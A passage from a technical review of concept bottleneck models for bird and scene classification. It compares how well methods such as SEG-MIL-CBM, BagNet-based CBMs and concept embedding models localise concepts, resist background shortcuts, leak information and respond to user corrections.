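Prasse and colleagues tested whether DCBM links concepts to the right image by placing a photograph in a 2×2 grid with three others and applying Grad-CAM to that photograph's top five concepts. On CUB, 34% of the heat map fell in the correct quarter, compared with 25% by chance. On Places365, a collection of scenes, 65% did. The researchers point out that different birds share concepts, so some of the heat map should fall on the other photographs. The test measures only whether DCBM found the right photograph, not whether it found the right part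 of the bird. DCBM still classified up to 82.4% of CUB photographs correctly, more than the other CBMs in the comparison.

### Whether segments reduce reliance on the background

A model that uses evidence from the right image regions should depend less on misleading backgrounds. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* tested this on Waterbirds, where the model must tell water birds from land birds and most training photographs have a matching background. It also used Pawrious, a set of generated dog images in which 90% of companion dogs appear in snow and 90% of working dogs appear in jungle. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of class and background where the model does worst.

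| Model | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Pawrious, average | Pawrious, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 97.3 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 75.6 |
| Label-free CBM | 81.8 | 54.6 | 94.7 | 46.7 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 80.6 | 57.9 | 91.2 | 19.3 |
| SALF-CBM, reimplemented | 78.9 | 65.1 | – | – |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 85.7 | 72.0 | 97.7 | 87.4 |
| GroupDRO | 96.0 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 86.7 |

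SEG-MIL-CBM had the best worst-group accuracy of the concept models on both datasets. On Waterbirds, it was still 14 points behind GroupDRO, which doesn't use concepts. GroupDRO directly reduces the error on the worst group, but it needs background labels during training.

Segmentation contributes less to this result than it appears to from the table. In the paper's ablation on Waterbirds, the full model had a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%. A version that treated the whole photograph as a single segment reached 68.7%, which was still better than the older concept models. Weighting all segments equally gave 66.5%, so segmentation helped only when the model could give segments different weights. Removing the loss that ties concepts to their names made no clear difference (72.0%).

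The model had also learned to use the background. Given only the pixels outside its segments, it classified 91% and 97% of photographs correctly in two of the four groups but only 30% and 35% in the other two, as a model that judged birds by their surroundings would. Combining all the segments into one image raised worst-group accuracy on the same photographs from 70.5% to 78.1%. Both inputs contain essentially the same pixels, so the gain can't come from removing more background.

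These results modestly support the idea that better localisation improves robustness, but they cover only background shortcuts, not shortcuts between parts of the bird.

### Inputs and failures

The models differ in how much a user must supply and in what the concept evidence can contain.

| Model | What it needs besides images and class labels | Source of the concept evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PF-CBM | Concept labels, a concept-to-part table, keypoints for a few dozen images | Part features that may describe the whole image |
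| PEEB | Part names, a description of each part for each class, a detector to supply boxes | One patch's features per part, which may describe the whole image |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | A concept list, CLIP, a detector and a segmenter | Masked segments |
| Prototype-grounded model | Concept labels, and masks or a pretrained segmenter | Masked parts, or the whole image on CUB |
| DCBM | A segmenter or detector, and CLIP | The whole image |

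PF-CBM takes little work to annotate for birds, but its location prior suits photographs of one object in a fairly standard pose, as Ramachandram acknowledges. A mistake in its attention affects many concepts at once. If the tail query attends to a branch, the model predicts all 40 tail concepts from the branch.

Hidden parts cause a similar problem. PF-CBM's attention weights must add up to 1, so the tail query attends to some part of the image even when the tail is out of view. PEEB likewise always picks a best-matching patch for "tail". Neither model has a built-in way to indicate that a part is hidden, so a user should check that the part is visible before trusting the concept.

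Segmentation fails differently. If SAM misses the beak, SEG-MIL-CBM computes the class score from the remaining segments. If SAM puts the bird and the water behind it in one segment, that segment's concepts can come from either, though the user can see the error in the mask. The prototype-grounded model can represent an absent object. On synthetic scenes with fewer objects than expected, it matched the empty slot to a black prototype image.

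## Restricting each concept score to a small patch

PF-CBM and PEEB pick out a patch for each part of the bird, but the features of that patch may already describe the whole bird. Saralajew and colleagues ruled this out with a backbone whose features at each position depend only on a small square of pixels. They use the resulting model to measure how much of a CBM's accuracy comes from evidence elsewhere in the image, and to find out which patch a model uses when it can use only one. They don't propose their model as a competitor to other CBMs.

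### How a BagNet limits the receptive field

The backbone is a BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. In an ordinary ResNet, 3×3 convolutions combine each position with its eight neighbours, so each of these layers widens the receptive field. Two in a row cover 5×5 pixels and three cover 7×7, and the field grows faster once the network shrinks its grid. *This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) gives the final receptive field of a ResNet-50 as 427×427 pixels, which is larger than an entire 224-pixel-wide photograph. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of the 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 ones, which process each position separately. Their three versions limit each position's receptive field to a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide.

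Patches this small hold a surprising amount of information. On ImageNet, the correct class was among the model's five best guesses for 87.6% of images with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. The main practical drawback of a BagNet is speed. It processed about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for a ResNet-50, because it keeps a finer grid.

A model can rely on the wrong part of an image even when we know exactly which patch produced its prediction. The BagNets often recognised the tench, a fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the training photographs tend to hold the fish up.

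### From patches to concept scores

For a bird photograph 224 pixels wide, the 33-pixel version (BagNet-33) has a grid of 24×24 positions, with centres 8 pixels apart. Each concept $j$ has its own small network, called a head, which computes a vector $z_j(u,v)$ at every position. The model compares this vector with a learned concept vector $p_j$ by cosine similarity and keeps the highest value:

$$s_j(x) = \max_{u,v} \frac{z_j(u,v) \cdot p_j}{\lVert z_j(u,v) \rVert \, \lVert p_j \rVert}.$$

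The score lies between −1 and 1 and comes entirely from one patch. Changing pixels outside that patch can't lower the score, because the patch would still give the same value, but it can raise the score if another patch becomes a better match. Pasting a grey forehead into the sky could therefore change the prediction for "grey forehead" from absent to present, so even this model doesn't satisfy locality in the strict sense of Raman and colleagues.

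Cosine similarity ignores the length of the feature vector. In a standard CBM, a long vector can push up many concept scores at once, whatever direction it points in. Saralajew and colleagues analysed one such CBM and found that the lengths of the feature and weight vectors explained 99.7% of the variation in its scores. Fixing both lengths lowered its species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% but its concept accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.6%. They conclude that the lengths carry species information. However, this CBM had learned little about the concepts, since a model that marks nearly every concept absent gets about 79% of CUB's concept labels right.

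The heads are separate because the model uses cosine similarity. If "grey wing" and "striped wing" have perpendicular concept vectors, a single feature vector can have a similarity of at most 0.71 with both at once. With four perpendicular concepts, the limit is 0.5. Separate heads give each concept its own feature vector, so one patch can match several concepts well.

The published training loss applies a sigmoid directly to the score, which limits the probabilities to the range 27% to 73%. These probabilities are useful for deciding whether a concept is present, but a user shouldn't read them as the model's confidence.

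### Accuracy at each patch size

Saralajew and colleagues trained most versions on concept labels alone, then froze the concept scores and fitted a linear probe to predict the species from them. The table gives results for class-level labels, in percent.

| Backbone | Heads | Training | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8 | 92.9 | 72.1 |
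| BagNet-33 | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4 | 83.2 | 42.8 |
| BagNet-17 | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0 | 80.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet-9 | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2 | 74.0 | 15.9 |
| ResNet50 | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5 | 84.0 | 64.7 |
| BagNet-33 | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2 | 70.5 | 20.6 |
| BagNet-33 | Separate | Concepts and species | 70.6 | 72.4 | 55.0 |

Species accuracy falls steeply as the patches shrink. Saralajew and colleagues infer that most of the species information in the ResNet50 model's concept scores came from outside a local patch.

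Concept predictions also get worse, which complicates this reading. A 9-pixel patch is too small to show the shape of a wing, and less accurate concept scores would make species predictions less accurate even if every score came from the right part. BagNet-9's concept accuracy is 76.2%, lower than a model would get by marking every concept absent, although it still ranks photographs better than chance as measured by AUC.

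The ResNet50 with a shared head allows a fairer comparison. It ranks photographs by concept about as well as BagNet-33 with separate heads, with an AUC of 84.0% compared with 83.2%. But predicting species from its concept scores is 64.7% accurate, compared with 42.8% for BagNet-33. Worse concept predictions can't easily explain a 22-point gap between models with almost the same AUC. The models differ in their heads as well as their backbones, so the comparison supports the inference but doesn't prove it.

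Changing the backbone may have side effects, and Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test every combination of settings. Every version in the table uses cosine similarity, so the only evidence about vector lengths comes from the separate, weaker CBM.

Adding a species loss to BagNet-33 raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but cut concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, so the scores became worse at representing the concepts they are named after. A joint CBM need not lose concept accuracy in this way. The joint model of Koh and colleagues, whose backbone could use the whole image, got 96.9% of concept labels right. Perhaps a small patch rarely contains enough evidence to satisfy both losses, but the size of the drop may also depend on how heavily training weighted each loss.

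When Saralajew and colleagues rounded BagNet-33's scores to zeros and ones, species accuracy rose from 42.8% to 46.0%. Rounding can't add information, so the linear probe must have missed some of what the original scores contained. The species accuracies in the table are therefore minimum estimates of the species information in the scores. The result also shows that hard (rounded) concepts can carry as much usable species information as soft ones.

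### What the true labels can support

To judge whether 43% is high or low, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the species using only the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph. A small neural network did best, with 37.5% accuracy. When they left out labels that workers had marked as not visible, the network again got 37.5%, a linear classifier 32.5% and gradient-boosted decision trees 36.0%. Keeping only the labels marked as definite reduced accuracy to about 25%, because this discarded nearly half the labels.

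Saralajew and colleagues expect concept scores that carry only the information in the labels to support a species accuracy within a range centered on 37%. They place BagNet-33 within that range with both class-level labels (43%) and instance-level labels (25%).

That band is very wide, and the comparison with 43% mixes two kinds of labels. The reference uses the workers' labels, while the model that reached 43% was trained on class-level labels. Each species has its own combination of class-level labels, so a classifier given the true ones could identify every species. The workers' labels contain mistakes, and a yes-or-no label can't record how grey a forehead is. A model that read every part correctly might therefore exceed 37% without using a shortcut.

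The choice of labels matters just as much for a measure of leakage in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). It defines leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts:

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{Acc}_{\text{model}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{optimal}},\ 0).$$

In Saralajew and colleagues' tests, a standard CBM trained on instance-level labels classified 58.2% of the photographs correctly. If 37.5% is used as a stand-in for the optimum, its leakage would be about 21 points. With class-level labels the optimum is 100%, so no model could show leakage, even one that recognises the species and looks up its concepts.

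Even a close match with 37% would show only that two sets of concept values contain similar amounts of species information. The scores could still come from the wrong part of the bird.

### Reading the rest of the bird from its head

A BagNet lets a tester check this without a separate attribution method, because the highest-scoring position identifies the patch. Saralajew and colleagues located this patch for each correctly predicted concept and measured how often the patch's centre lay within about 34 pixels of the right keypoint (PCK at 0.15). They did not use the keypoints in training.

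| Part | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the model predicts body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head, as we would expect if it infers concepts from the species. When it predicts a tail concept from a 33-pixel patch on the head that doesn't show the tail, it can't be using the tail itself.

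The 0.80 for head concepts also doesn't show that the model can distinguish them from other concepts, because a model that used a head patch for every concept would do well on them too. That behavior would explain the tested model's near-chance 51.9% on the test that compares concepts such as a white belly and a white throat.

With instance-level labels, the rate for the wing also nearly doubled, and the result on that test rose to 56.9%. But the rates for the tail (0.08) and the leg (0.04) are close to or below the chance level of about 0.07, so they are no evidence that the model can find these parts. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that tails and legs are too small and too close to the edge for the grid. This can't be the whole explanation for tails, since the centres are only 8 pixels apart and a tail is often longer than a bill.

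A patch extends 16 pixels from its centre in each direction, so it can contain the keypoint only if its centre is less than about 23 pixels from it. At a limit of 22 pixels, the overall hit rates were 0.28 for class-level labels and 0.33 for instance-level labels, so in roughly two-thirds or more of the cases the patch that produced the score did not contain the keypoint. The patch could still show another piece of the same part, especially if the part is a wing, but some of the hits at 34 pixels must come from patches that show mostly a neighbouring part.

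Small patches can work better when the model can't infer the answer from other regions. Djoumessi and colleagues built a part-prototype network on BagNet-33 to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional eye scans. An ophthalmologist marked the deposits in 40 test images. On average, 84% of the patches that best matched the disease prototypes contained a deposit. When the researchers hid everything except the best-matching patches, the model separated healthy from diseased scans as well as it had with the full images.

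The classification task explains much of the difference. In the eye scans, the model had to detect deposits that healthy tissue elsewhere wouldn't reveal, whereas a bird's head does reveal the usual colour of its tail. Djoumessi and colleagues' model also had no named concepts, so it didn't have to distinguish one kind of deposit from another in the test. Saralajew and colleagues caution that their results cover only CUB and its 112 standard concepts, and the size of the head bias could be quite different on other datasets.

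### Hiding the named part

Saralajew and colleagues ran their blurring test, with its two control masks, on BagNet-33 and a CEM trained on class-level labels. The table gives the average fall in the concept score. The figures for the control masks are calculated from the published differences.

| Area blurred | BagNet-33 (scores from −1 to 1) | CEM (scores from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Named part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
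| Random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |

The two columns use different scales, and the models differ in backbone and in how they crop the photographs, so the useful comparison is within each column. For BagNet-33, hiding the named part lowered the score by 0.355 more than hiding a random area did. For the CEM, the difference was only 0.017, and hiding an unrelated part had almost the same effect as hiding the named part.

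The CEM's scores are probabilities, so if the model was very confident, a change of 0.034 may understate how much its evidence changed. This can't explain why the effects of related and unrelated parts didn't differ, because high confidence would shrink both.

BagNet-33's response to blurring unrelated parts is more informative than its response to blurring the named ones. Blurring can lower a score in this model only if it touches the patch that produced the score, so the drop of 0.284 means that the blurred unrelated part often overlapped this patch. Some overlaps don't show that the model used the wrong region, since a mask over the breast can reach the belly. But the results by part again suggest that many scores come from the head. Hiding the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while hiding any other named part lowered the scores of its concepts by only 0.135. Most of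 the average drop of 0.437 therefore comes from head concepts.

Blurring the named part changed the CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of cases but barely moved its concept scores, so a user comparing the scores would find almost no reason for the new prediction. The change probably comes from the vectors behind the scores. With instance-level labels, the CEM classified 67.5% of photographs correctly, and a linear probe reached 68.6% from the vectors but only 52.2% from the scores. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) similarly reports that the CEM's species accuracy fell only slightly when training used fewer of CUB's concept labels, so a large part of that accuracy didn't depend on the missing concepts.

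### The case for keeping some leakage

A CEM that classifies birds well using information outside its named concepts may be what a user needs. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some of this leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model restricted to that list will struggle to recognise reptiles, however well it predicts the other concepts. Complete lists are rare because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a future task will need.

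He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose the representation of concept $i$ consists of a component $\bar C_i$, which changes when a user corrects the concept, and a residual $R_i$, which doesn't. With $R$ for all the residuals together, $X$ for the image, $Y$ for the class and $C_{-i}$ for all concepts except $i$, the conditions are

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C),$$

$$I(\bar C_i; Y \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(C_i; Y \mid C_{-i}).$$

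The first, sufficiency, requires the residuals to hold all the information about the class that is in the image but not in the listed concepts. The second, localization, requires the information about a concept to stay in the component that the user can correct. "Localization" here refers to a place in the model's representation, not in the image.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalises wrong class predictions made after every concept has been set to its true value. He tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts, using a hybrid CBM that passes 500 unnamed numbers to the class predictor alongside the concept scores. It classified 73.3% of photographs correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM, and its concept AUC was almost the same (93.7% against 93.9%). Correcting its concepts raised its accuracy further.

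The class predictor also gave its largest weights to mostly the same concepts as the independent CBM did. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five highest-weighted concepts. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starts shared 4.5, while the hybrid CBM without the added loss shared only 2.0 with the independent CBM.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) takes the opposing view that information outside the concept set makes a model less interpretable and harder to correct, and that CEMs tend to make the problem worse. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that critics rarely define interpretability in a testable way. He adds that if important concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can give only a partial explanation.

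His experiments make a good case for giving the missing information a separate channel, but they don't show that the named concepts come from the right regions. He used class-level labels, and a model could reach a high concept AUC on them by predicting every concept from the animal's head. The overlap in weights shows how the class predictor uses the concept scores, but not which image regions they come from. A user could reasonably accept 500 unnamed numbers that help identify the species but object to a "black tail" score that comes from the head.

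Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be useful and ask only that researchers find out where the extra accuracy comes from. A model could satisfy both sides by computing its named concepts from small patches and passing the remaining information through a separate channel. Neither paper tests this combination.

### Corrections that make the prediction worse

Leakage can also make an accurate correction harmful. Suppose a hybrid CBM often mistakes the grey forehead of one species for brown, and its class predictor has learned that "brown" together with an unnamed signal indicates that species. If a user corrects "brown" to "grey", the class predictor receives a combination that was rare in training, and its prediction may change from right to wrong.

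Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Espinosa Zarlenga, study this problem in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as the change in the average task loss $\mathcal R$:

$$\eta(S) = \mathcal R_S - \mathcal R_\varnothing.$$

They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The proof is consistent with Espinosa Zarlenga's earlier paper, which says that no property of the concept representations alone can guarantee useful corrections, because the class predictor matters too.

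An experiment on CUB is a harder test of the proposed loss. It used hybrid CBMs trained on 80 different sets of 50 concepts, with the concepts corrected one at a time in 512 random orders. With the proposed loss, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average task loss slightly. But in 91.2% of the orders, the task loss rose above its starting value at some point. This matters because few users would correct all 50.

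Verghese and colleagues then added another loss, which penalises any rise in the task loss when one more concept is corrected:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb E\left[\max(\ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S,\ 0)\right].$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the task loss for one photograph after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. Adding this loss reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and barely changed species accuracy (78.1% compared with 78.2%).

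The harm was usually small. With only the first added loss, the average task loss rose by at most 0.0054 in a typical model, and adding the second reduced this maximum to 0.0004. An order counts as harmful if it raises the average task loss at all. Because these are averages over many photographs, a correction could still do much more damage in an individual case.

None of this tests the claim that a misplaced concept makes corrections unreliable. Verghese and colleagues took their corrections from the labels and didn't check which image regions the concept scores came from, while Saralajew and colleagues checked the regions but didn't test corrections. A direct test could split a model's concepts into two groups by how much each score changes when the named part is hidden, then compare how much correcting each group improves the species prediction. The groups should start with similar concept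 accuracy, because correcting a concept that is often wrong can improve the prediction more.
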